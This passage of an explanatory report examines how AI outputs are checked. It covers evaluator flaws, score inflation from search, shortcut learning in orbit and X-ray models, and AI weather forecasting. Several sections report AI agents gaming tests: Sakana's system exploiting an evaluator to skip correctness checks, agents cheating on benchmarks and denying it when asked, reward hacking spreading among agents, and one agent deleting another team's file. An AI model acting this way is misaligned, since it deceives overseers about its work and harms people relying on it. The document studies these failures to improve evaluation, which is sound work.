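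An evaluator can also have a specification gap, meaning that it calculates the score correctly but omits something the user cares about. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would lead the system to valid solutions. Users often learn what they should have specified only when they see a high-scoring answer they don't want.

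### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with an evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels. These are small programs that run on Nvidia graphics processors (unrelated to Lean's kernel), and faster ones make AI models cheaper to train. Sakana claimed that its system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The evaluator was supposed to measure each kernel's speed and check that it gave the right answer.

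People outside the company soon found that the claims were wrong. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup, and OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer attributed the problem to a subtle bug in the code. In its statement of 22 February, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana credited a reader known as main_horse, who had tested the published kernels.

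Sakana admitted that its system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company as saying that, in a number of cases, this had "allowed it to avoid checking for correctness". Without that check, a kernel can appear very fast because it skips some of its work. The article's update reports that outside analysis failed to verify the claimed speedups, so there is no reliable figure to replace the 10-to-100-fold claim.

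Readers found the flaw by running the kernels and examining the code, not by studying the language model's weights. A perfect account of the model's internals might have explained why it wrote such a kernel, but the mistake that let the kernel through was in Sakana's evaluator, where people could read it. Conditions for checking were unusually good because Sakana had published the kernels, so outsiders could compare the kernels' outputs with those of the original PyTorch code. They could not have done this if Sakana had published only the speedups.

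### Why searching weakens a test

Suppose that one in every 10,000 programs a model writes exploits a flaw in the evaluator, and that these programs score higher than any that don't. Someone who tests a single program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fooled. Someone who tests 100,000 programs with the same evaluator and keeps the best is almost certain to pick one that exploits the flaw, because the chance that none of them does is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.00005. An evolutionary search can find an exploit sooner, because it has the model write more programs like the ones that scored well.

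A high score is therefore weaker evidence once a system has optimised against the test that produced it, unless the test has no flaws. Whether the 593 spheres overlap, for example, doesn't depend on how many arrangements the search tried first. But people rarely know that a test has no flaws, as the bugs in Lean's kernel showed.

Searching can inflate the winning score even when there is nothing to exploit. Timing the same program twice gives slightly different results. Suppose every candidate is exactly as fast as the original program, and the measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5%. The more candidates someone times, the better the luckiest one looks:

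| Programs timed | Average apparent gain of the best one | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 16.2% | 0% |

Usually some candidates really are faster than others. If their true speeds also vary with a standard deviation of 5%, the best of 100 will appear about 17.7% faster than average, but its true advantage will be only about 8.9%. Half of the variance in the scores is noise, so on average half of the winner's lead is noise too. Reporting only the best of twenty models, or only the best run in an AI-written paper, overstates the result in the same way.

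Timing the winning program again removes this inflation, because the new measurement errors did not affect which program won. If the program exploits a flaw in the evaluator, timing it again with the same evaluator will not reveal the exploit, because the score will be wrong in the same way every time.

### Building better evaluators

Exact arithmetic removes one source of flaws. Computers normally round numbers to about 16 digits, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3, and a search can find candidates for which many small errors add up. Storing numbers as fractions avoids this, because 1/10 + 2/10 is exactly 3/10. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that rounded its numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. For the touching spheres, they accepted a total overlap below roughly 10⁻²⁰, then used a mathematical argument to show that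 the arrangement could be turned into one with no overlap.

A second evaluator helps most when it uses a different method. One of the 67 problems is to arrange overlapping triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. The team calculated the area with standard geometry software, then estimated it by sampling many points and counting how many fell inside a triangle. A mistake in the geometry software would probably not affect the count. As with Lean's checkers, though, a search that optimises against both evaluators may find a way to exploit flaws in both.

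Developers can prevent this by keeping some tests hidden from the search. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies AI agents that improve GPU kernels and algorithms using one visible set of tests, then evaluates their code on hidden tasks. If the visible score rises and the hidden one does not, the agents have improved the score without improving the program. But a hidden test becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly change their system and keep whichever version does best on it, because they are then optimising against that test themselves.

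Many existing evaluators need to be made harder to exploit. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents. Leading models could game the checker in 323 tasks (16%) when given only the task description. The team proposes strengthening checkers through an automated loop of attacks and repairs. The loop can fix only the flaws that the attacking model finds, so a checker that resists today's models may not resist next year's.

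### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan publishes current cheating rates for AI agents in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports more of the results in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
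|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but those near the top are less certain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than gaming a score. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

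Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, a search of 500 attempts would have about a 98% chance of including at least one cheat if the attempts were independent. The real rate depends heavily on the task.

Checking the final answer sometimes can't reveal cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, each of which had a secret answer for the model to find. The models gave the right answer in 41.5% of runs on average, but they did so without cheating, for example by looking up a published solution, in only 26.1%. A copied answer is identical to an honest one, so the auditors had to read the records of the models' work. The 41.5% is weak evidence of how the models would do on a problem that nobody has solved, though someone who wants only the answer may not care where it came from.

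The strictest instructions not to cheat lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still got some answers by cheating. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated is also unreliable. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

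### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents working in teams often build on one another's accepted work, much as AlphaEvolve builds on its best programs. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test what happens when some of that work is produced by cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

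When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", and 4% among those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying of the cheat from 96% to 68%.

Cheats spread even when they were caught. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record cheated themselves. Vaid suggests that the label may act as permission and that the teammate's code also demonstrates a method that works. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

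Most of this evidence comes from changing what the agents saw and counting what they did. Vaid also used a probe, a simple detector trained on a model's activations, on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The probe scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the model's internal state resembled its state when told that cheating was allowed. The score was 0.49 for a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 for the same cheat without a label. This fits the idea that the label acts as permission, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the label experiments are much stronger evidence.

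Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The technology site tbreak reports a similar outcome in a research team's experiment with AI agents working on proofs. The agents had genuinely solved 37 problems when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and agents used it to clear the other 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected but had no way to stop it.

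Cheating does not always spread this easily. Vaid ran most of the experiments on a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. When the 256-agent networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

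## Planetary orbits and chest X-rays: accurate outputs from the wrong rule

A model can make correct predictions on a sound test, without cheating, and still have learned a rule that fails on a slightly different problem. For example, one model predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly but could not work out the force that holds planets in orbit. Other models detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays partly from the lettering on the images.

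### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted the planets' positions very well but did not explain them. Isaac Newton later did so with a law of gravitation:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The same law also applies to falling apples and the tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not describe.

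Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model trained only to predict orbits would go beyond describing them, as Kepler did, and learn the Newtonian laws that explain them. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems outside its training data, the predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Even 100 steps ahead, the average squared error was about a thousandth of that from assuming the planet had stayed still.

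The team then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small new dataset) to predict the force on a planet instead of its next position. The dataset gave the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system. The model predicted the force poorly at the other points.

They repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated solar systems, asking only for the strength of the force. To see what law the answers implied, they used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the model's answers gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

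F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which leaves out distance altogether. As a check, the team gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar known cases, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its answers all five times. The transformer's failure was therefore not due to a lack of examples.

The five formulas are good evidence that the transformer's answers did not follow Newton's law, but little evidence of what the model computed instead. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find for any set of numbers, including bad guesses. Another sample of bad guesses will usually give another formula, so getting five formulas does not show that the transformer contains five laws of gravity.

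### How the inductive bias probe works

Force is only one quantity, and a model might have learned Newtonian mechanics and still do poorly on that task. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another. A model that has learned how a system works should generalize from new examples in ways that are consistent with that system.

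Their simplest case is a counter that starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. Each move shifts it left or right or leaves it in place. A model trains on long sequences of moves and learns to predict legal ones. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so a model that has learned about positions should treat them alike.

To test this, the researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 sequences with the matching labels, and have it label other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from a fresh copy each time, and compare the answers for pairs of sequences. Two sequences that end at the same position should always get the same label, and two that end at different positions should often get different ones. The second requirement is needed because a model that labelled everything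 0 would meet the first.

The researchers put both results on scales where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but it scored only 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart.

Newton's laws predict orbits from the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies. Researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the orbit model on simple functions of these quantities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for very similar ones.

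The team also tested models trained on the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. The models had apparently kept what they needed to predict the next move and lost some other details of the board.

A model can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful. On Othello, the trained transformer scored no better than an untrained one that the team fine-tuned on the same small datasets. But when the team trained both to report which colour had more pieces on the board, the previously trained model was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Its original training had clearly taught it something about the board that the probe did not detect.

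The probe is a form of output testing because it compares answers without examining the model's internals. But it requires retraining the model, which goes beyond Shen's level 2, where people can run a model at will. Vafa and colleagues could not retrain three commercial language models, so they put ten known force values for each solar system in the prompt and asked for the rest. Most of the results were poor, though the trial was small, it used models from 2025, and the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces.

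### Whether the test destroyed the knowledge

Two replies appeared in February 2026, and both looked inside the models. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit model had encoded the physics and that fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the experiment but left the model's weights unchanged, and looked for a weighted sum of its activations that matched the true force. On solar systems unlike those in the training data, the sum's correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. The neurons that fine-tuning changed most also tracked a planet's speed and distance less closely than before.

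Internò and colleagues blame the narrowness of the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass as the sun. This may explain the failure in our own solar system, but not in the larger experiment, where the stars' masses varied tenfold and the formulas were still nonsense. Their own formula contains a 1/r² term, as Newton's law does, but it adds a separate term for mass and distance where Newton's law multiplies by the masses.

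Information that someone can extract from a model is also not necessarily information that the model uses. Vafa and colleagues had already noted that researchers can often read several different descriptions of a situation from the same activations. Still, the warning about fine-tuning is serious, and it applies in both directions. When Internò and colleagues tested supernova models that predicted badly, the unchanged activations gave the energy with an error of about 140%. Full fine-tuning cut this to 18%, so a tester could easily have credited the original model with something it learned during the test.

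Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the orbit model failed and trace the failure to its design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones. The finished model had only a rough map of space, so it couldn't measure distance accurately enough to calculate gravity.

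Liu and colleagues trained new models on the actual coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. Two recent positions are enough to apply Newton's laws, because they show where a planet is and how fast it is moving. The model limited to two positions encoded the force almost perfectly. A model with 100 positions encoded the force less well but encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. It also predicted future positions more accurately than the two-position model, because fitting an ellipse to many points reduces the effect of small errors.

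This makes it less clear that the orbit model learned a "wrong" rule. A planet orbiting a single star does move in an ellipse, so a model that fits ellipses has a correct description and, on this task, a better one. Its rule fails only on questions about forces or about orbits that aren't ellipses.

### Why good predictions don't identify the rule

Philosophers of science say that data underdetermine a theory when incompatible theories fit them equally well. Suppose researchers test a blood-pressure drug at doses from 0 to 10 milligrams and find that pressure falls by 2 points per milligram. Two rules for the fall in pressure at dose x are

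A(x) = 2x

B(x) = 2x − 3 × max(0, x − 10)

The last part of rule B is zero up to 10 milligrams and grows after that.

| Dose (mg) | Fall under rule A | Fall under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 | 24 | 18 |
| 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 20 | 40 | 10 |

A handful of patients on 15 milligrams would probably show which rule is right, but a million more on doses up to 10 milligrams would not help. A neural network could easily contain rule B, since a single neuron can compute max(0, x − 10). That neuron would output zero for every dose in the training data, so fitting the data would not correct it.

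*Position* (McCormick, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this is normal when scientists use AI to look for mechanisms in large datasets. They usually observe proxies, measurable signs of the thing they care about. In the 19th century, for example, many doctors thought that bad air caused epidemics. Smells, damp and sewage did predict disease, and cleaning up filthy districts often improved health. But those signs were just as consistent with germs. Researchers could tell the two theories apart only with new kinds of evidence, such as comparisons between households with different water supplies.

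McCormick's main example is Gregor Mendel's peas. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants with one another, the four combinations of seed shape and colour appeared in the ratio 9:3:3:1. His theory of inheritance predicts this, but so does a rule that ignores the parents and gives each seed a 3/4 chance of being round and a separate 3/4 chance of being yellow. The theory and the rule make different predictions when a hybrid is crossed with a plant that has wrinkled green seeds. Among 1,200 offspring, Mendel's theory predicts about 300 of each kind, while the rule that ignores the parents still predicts 675, 225, 225 and 75.

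Two mechanisms can produce identical data but imply different answers to some question, such as what a higher dose will do. McCormick also proves that no method that sees only the data can then guarantee an error rate below 50%, however much data of the same kind it has. The method must behave the same way in both cases, so if it gives the first answer more than half the time, it will be wrong more than half the time when the second mechanism is the true one. McCormick thinks language models add a further danger because they can turn a set of possible explanations into one fluent story.

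McCormick proposes three standards for anyone who claims that an AI system has found a mechanism. Each claim should come with a "mechanism card" that states the claim's assumptions, what those assumptions settle, and at least one result that would refute the claim. If several mechanisms still fit the evidence, the researchers should report them all and any conclusions they share. They should also test the claim where rival mechanisms disagree, for example by intervening in the system or collecting data in a new setting. Researchers did this with AlphaFold 3 by altering a protein's binding pocket.

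One objection is that scientists can prefer the simplest explanation, as most people would by choosing rule A for the drug. McCormick replies that simplicity is a further assumption, which researchers should declare and test, because rule B might be the true one. He accepts that models can be valuable for screening, design and suggesting hypotheses without a mechanism. His demanding standards apply only to people who claim more than good predictions.

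### What the X-ray models learned

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but has no stable connection with the thing being studied. Medical images contain many shortcuts. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) describes networks trained on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. On new images from the same two systems, a network scored 0.931 on AUC, the ranking measure used in the aftershock study. On images from a third system, it scored 0.815. Ranking patients from the first two systems only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

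The COVID-19 pandemic made it even easier for networks to learn shortcuts. Researchers quickly published many networks that seemed to detect the disease in X-rays. Several had trained on COVID images from one source and images of other patients from another, so anything that differed between the sources separated the two groups perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) investigated what such networks learn.

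They trained networks by the published methods on 408 COVID images, mostly from websites and figures in scientific papers, and about 112,000 other images from a single American hospital. The networks did very well on held-back images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse when tested on the first collection, although all the Spanish images came from one region.

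DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the gap. It was just as large for simpler networks, and it remained when they counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID in the image, so less visible disease in the Spanish cases could not fully explain it.

Testing on the new hospitals' images exposed a problem but not its cause. To find the cause, the team made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The team also trained a second kind of network to alter ordinary X-rays until they resembled COVID ones, and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the letters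 and the borders.

The team used these methods to identify features the network might be relying on, then tested two of them by editing images. They swapped the side markers between a COVID image and an ordinary one. In the ordinary image, the new marker multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had a much smaller effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to appear in the COVID collection, multiplied the odds by about 700.

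The edits are output tests, and they are the most direct evidence that the networks used these features. But the team would have had little reason to test the effect of editing a patient's shoulders if the saliency maps had not highlighted that area. The apple labelled "phone" raised the same problem for Shen's view.

Some shortcuts would still have worked at new hospitals. In both collections, a network could use the patient's position in the image, which differed between COVID and other cases. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they had not trained on. If more men than women have COVID at both the training and test hospitals, a network that relies partly on sex will do better than chance at both. The team concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance,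 and that good results on outside data do not rule out shortcuts.

These networks probably did little harm. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) quotes DeGrave as saying that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID with a laboratory test.

### Looking for shortcuts since then

The audit shifted attention from network design to data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that new architectures made little difference to the results, while better data made a large one. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, so that a model can't identify the diagnosis by recognising the hospital.

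Researchers can also search a dataset for shortcuts before anyone relies on a model trained on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each respond to one irrelevant feature, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate COVID images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections assembled by medical professionals. This method can't rule out shortcuts based on features for which no one has built a detector.

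Poor performance on outside data remains common. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (2026) tested nine deep networks that detect heart murmurs in sound recordings. On data like their training data, their AUCs ranged from about 0.82 to 0.90, and a network with 30 million weights did no better than one with about a million. Their results on two outside collections differed greatly from these scores and from each other. A simpler method fell from 0.69 to 0.32 on one of the collections, which is worse than guessing. Shortcuts may not be the whole cause, because differences in patients and recording equipment can also make the task harder.

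### Whether a wrong rule matters if the predictions are right

For many purposes, it doesn't matter if a model reaches accurate outputs by the wrong rule. Someone who wants a table of next year's planetary positions loses nothing if the model fits ellipses without representing gravity, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such a model may even predict the positions better. Similarly, reformers cleaned up districts because they believed a false theory that bad air caused disease, and those districts were still healthier as a result. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that taxpayers fund science mainly for its benefits and would probably accept a treatment for seizures that nobody understood.

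The same essay also gives the opposite answer. A model without a law of gravitation could predict the movements of points of light but could not send a rocket to the moon. Scientists often don't know in advance which predictions they will need, and much of a theory's value comes from answering questions that nobody had asked when it was new. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) similarly argues that discovery depends on mechanisms that scientists can reuse elsewhere. Whether people think the rule matters usually depends on whether they are considering unforeseen uses or only a fixed set of known ones.

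Even when a model is used only for a fixed list of purposes, a wrong rule can do harm if people combine the model's prediction with other knowledge. DeGrave describes a system that detects from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and therefore predicts a higher chance of COVID. Suppose that 20% of all patients at a clinic have COVID, and 40% of the elderly ones. A model that detects only age would output 40% for every elderly patient, which would be correct on average over many patients.

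A doctor who already knows the patient's age also starts from 40%. If the doctor treats the model's report as separate evidence from the lungs, combining the two correctly gives 64%, because age has been counted twice. Testing the model on patients of the same age would expose the problem, since it would give all of them the same number, but someone would first have to suspect that the model was detecting age.

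## Weather forecasts and climate projections

Neural networks now forecast the weather very well, and researchers are adapting similar networks to simulate the climate. A model that has learned a wrong rule does less harm if people find out quickly. Forecasters can check a one-day forecast the next day. Engineers who build storm drains today have to rely on projections of how heavy rainstorms will be in 2070, which nobody can check until about then.

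### How AI forecasts compare with physics-based ones

Conventional models divide the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and use the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each cell will change. Most AI weather models leave those equations out. A network, M, takes the state of the whole atmosphere at one time, x(t), and predicts its state a few hours later:

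x(t + Δt) = M(x(t))

Each prediction becomes the network's next input, so 40 six-hour steps give a ten-day forecast. Most of these networks learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an AI system, AIFS, and a physics-based system, IFS. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5% to 15% smaller than those of IFS for most variables up to 15 days ahead. For rain, AIFS gives up to an extra day's warning. It is also substantially better at predicting where tropical cyclones will go, but it tends to underestimate their strength, and its grid is coarser (31 km against 9 km). ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) reports further gains from a second version of AIFS, introduced on 12 May 2026. ECMWF says it aims to combine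 the two approaches rather than replace physics-based modelling with AI.

Other AI models also now predict the paths of cyclones better than physics-based models do. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared several with ECMWF's ensemble, a set of about 50 physics-based forecasts with small variations. For each storm, they turned the predicted positions into a probability map, then checked how much probability the map gave to the storm's actual position. A Google DeepMind model called FGN beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. Like AIFS, it underestimated the strongest winds.

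That weakness may be fixable. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, published in Nature in August 2026, describes a model trained on both global weather data and records of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its predictions of path, strength and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later.

Regular use also exposes faults. AIFS performed very well when it entered service, but later began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a fault that became known as "Rain Pox" (ECMWF, 2026). AIFS takes its starting conditions from the physics-based system, and an update to that system had changed the soil moisture. The network had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rain. This was a shortcut like those the X-ray models had learned, but anyone comparing the forecasts with the weather could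 see the false rain. ECMWF corrected the starting conditions and retrained the network with less weight on soil moisture.

Average scores can hide failures in rare weather. Chalumeau and colleagues note that tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's errors are about the same everywhere, doubling them inside cyclones would raise the global average error by only about 0.5%.

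*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers only cases where the temperature or wind at some place broke its record for that calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, counting each grid cell and time separately. Most of the AI models tested beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast across all of that year's weather, but the physics-based forecast was better on the records at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, as if their predictions were capped near the most extreme value in the training data.

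Testing only on cases where an extreme occurred favours a model that predicts extremes too often, because it leaves out false alarms. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast was for a record, and the physics-based model still did better. The AI models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

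Record-breaking weather differs from ordinary weather in many ways, so these results don't prove that missing training examples caused the errors. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by controlling what the training data contained. They used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train.

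Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the team removed strong cyclones by discarding every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, compared with about 1,013 on a normal day. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. The team prepared five training sets, trained five networks on each, and tested all 25 on Category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind, from 2018 to 2023.

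| Data removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong cyclones | About as good |
| All strong tropical cyclones | Far too weak |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific only | Intermediate, for western Pacific storms |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Intermediate, for North Atlantic storms |

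In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Networks trained on strong cyclones predicted this about a day late, but nearly all their forecasts reached Category 5. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then recovered slowly to a moderate Category 3. A forecaster could not have told from those forecasts that they were wrong. Networks trained with a random quarter of the data removed did well, so having less data did not cause the failure.

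The networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of Category 5 storms. No one could have identified from those scores alone which networks would miss a devastating hurricane.

The networks did much better when strong tropical cyclones from other oceans stayed in the training data. They predicted that all the tested storms would intensify, and many of the forecasts reached Category 5. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those from networks trained on the full data set. Strong storms from outside the tropics did not help, although they were in every training set and their pressure was just as low. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour. FourCastNet apparently needed examples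 of the same kind of storm, at similar strength, from somewhere in the world.

This may also explain why GraphCast, another AI model, predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* uses "translocation" for such forecasts, in which an event is new to one region but resembles events elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic physical relationship. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the inward push of air pressure in a cyclone roughly balances the outward effects of its rotation and the Earth's:

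g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the wind around it, g is the strength of gravity, and f depends on the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from networks trained on all the data broke this rule about as badly as those from networks trained without strong cyclones. So checking the forecasts' physics would not have revealed which networks would fail either.

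The experiment covered one model and one type of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to have the same limitation because they learn in a similar way. Newer models have produced better results, but their training data included strong cyclones, so those results don't show whether they share the limitation. In a warmer climate, some storms may be stronger than any on record in any ocean, leaving models no similar storm to learn from.

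### Schneider's argument for an auditable chain

In *Headlines and inside stories*, the climate scientist Tapio Schneider (2026) accepts opaque models when people can check their predictions quickly. He thinks people can trust a black-box weather model because they can check its forecasts every day, and AlphaFold because experimenters can measure the shapes of proteins. But sometimes people must act on a prediction before they can verify it, because verification is too slow, costly or dangerous. His examples include climate change and aircraft design, since nobody can flight-test an aircraft before building it.

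Schneider wrote the essay in response to the debate over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, in which many mathematicians valued understanding for its own sake. He argues that understanding also has a practical use when results can only be checked much later. Trust then has to rest on "an auditable causal chain from assumptions and input data to the predicted outcomes". Each link should have known limits and be separately testable.

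An engineer sizing a storm drain might start with a projected local warming of 3°C. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so it could hold 1.07³, or about 1.23, times as much. If heavy rain increases in proportion, a drain that now has to handle 100 mm of rain would have to handle 123 mm. A laboratory can confirm the 7% today, but the assumption that rain increases in proportion is less certain, because changes in the winds could make storms wetter or drier. An engineer who knows this can leave a margin for it, but a network that outputs only "123 mm" doesn't show which assumption is uncertain.

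### Models that learn only the uncertain parts

Climate models are least certain about clouds. Even the largest supercomputers can't simulate cloud formation in detail over the whole globe (EGU, *70 years of tech*, 2026), so modellers use formulas that estimate the combined effect of the clouds in a grid cell from the cell's average temperature, humidity and other conditions.

A hybrid model keeps the known physics and replaces some of these formulas with a neural network:

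rate of change of x = F(x) + N(x)

F contains the established equations, such as those for the movement of air, and N is the network's estimate of what the clouds do. At each step, the computer calculates F, runs the network on the conditions in each part of the atmosphere to get N, and adds the two to move the simulation forward. Modellers can also require the network's output to obey physical laws. For instance, if the network produces a kilogram of rain, it must also remove a kilogram of water from the air.

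The network is then one part of the model, so researchers can compare its output with measurements of real clouds or detailed simulations of a small area, without waiting until 2070. But it must also work in a warmer atmosphere than the one it was trained on. Using relative humidity as an input instead of total water vapour can help, because relative humidity changes much less with warming. Sun and colleagues warn against assuming, without a demonstration, that hybrid models can predict extremes absent from their training data.

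### Tuned numbers in physics-based models

Physics-based models also contain parts fitted to data. Haiden (2026) describes how ECMWF substantially improved its temperature forecasts by adjusting a number that controls how easily trees in its model lose water. A critic of Schneider could argue that tuning a climate model and training a network differ only in how many numbers people adjust.

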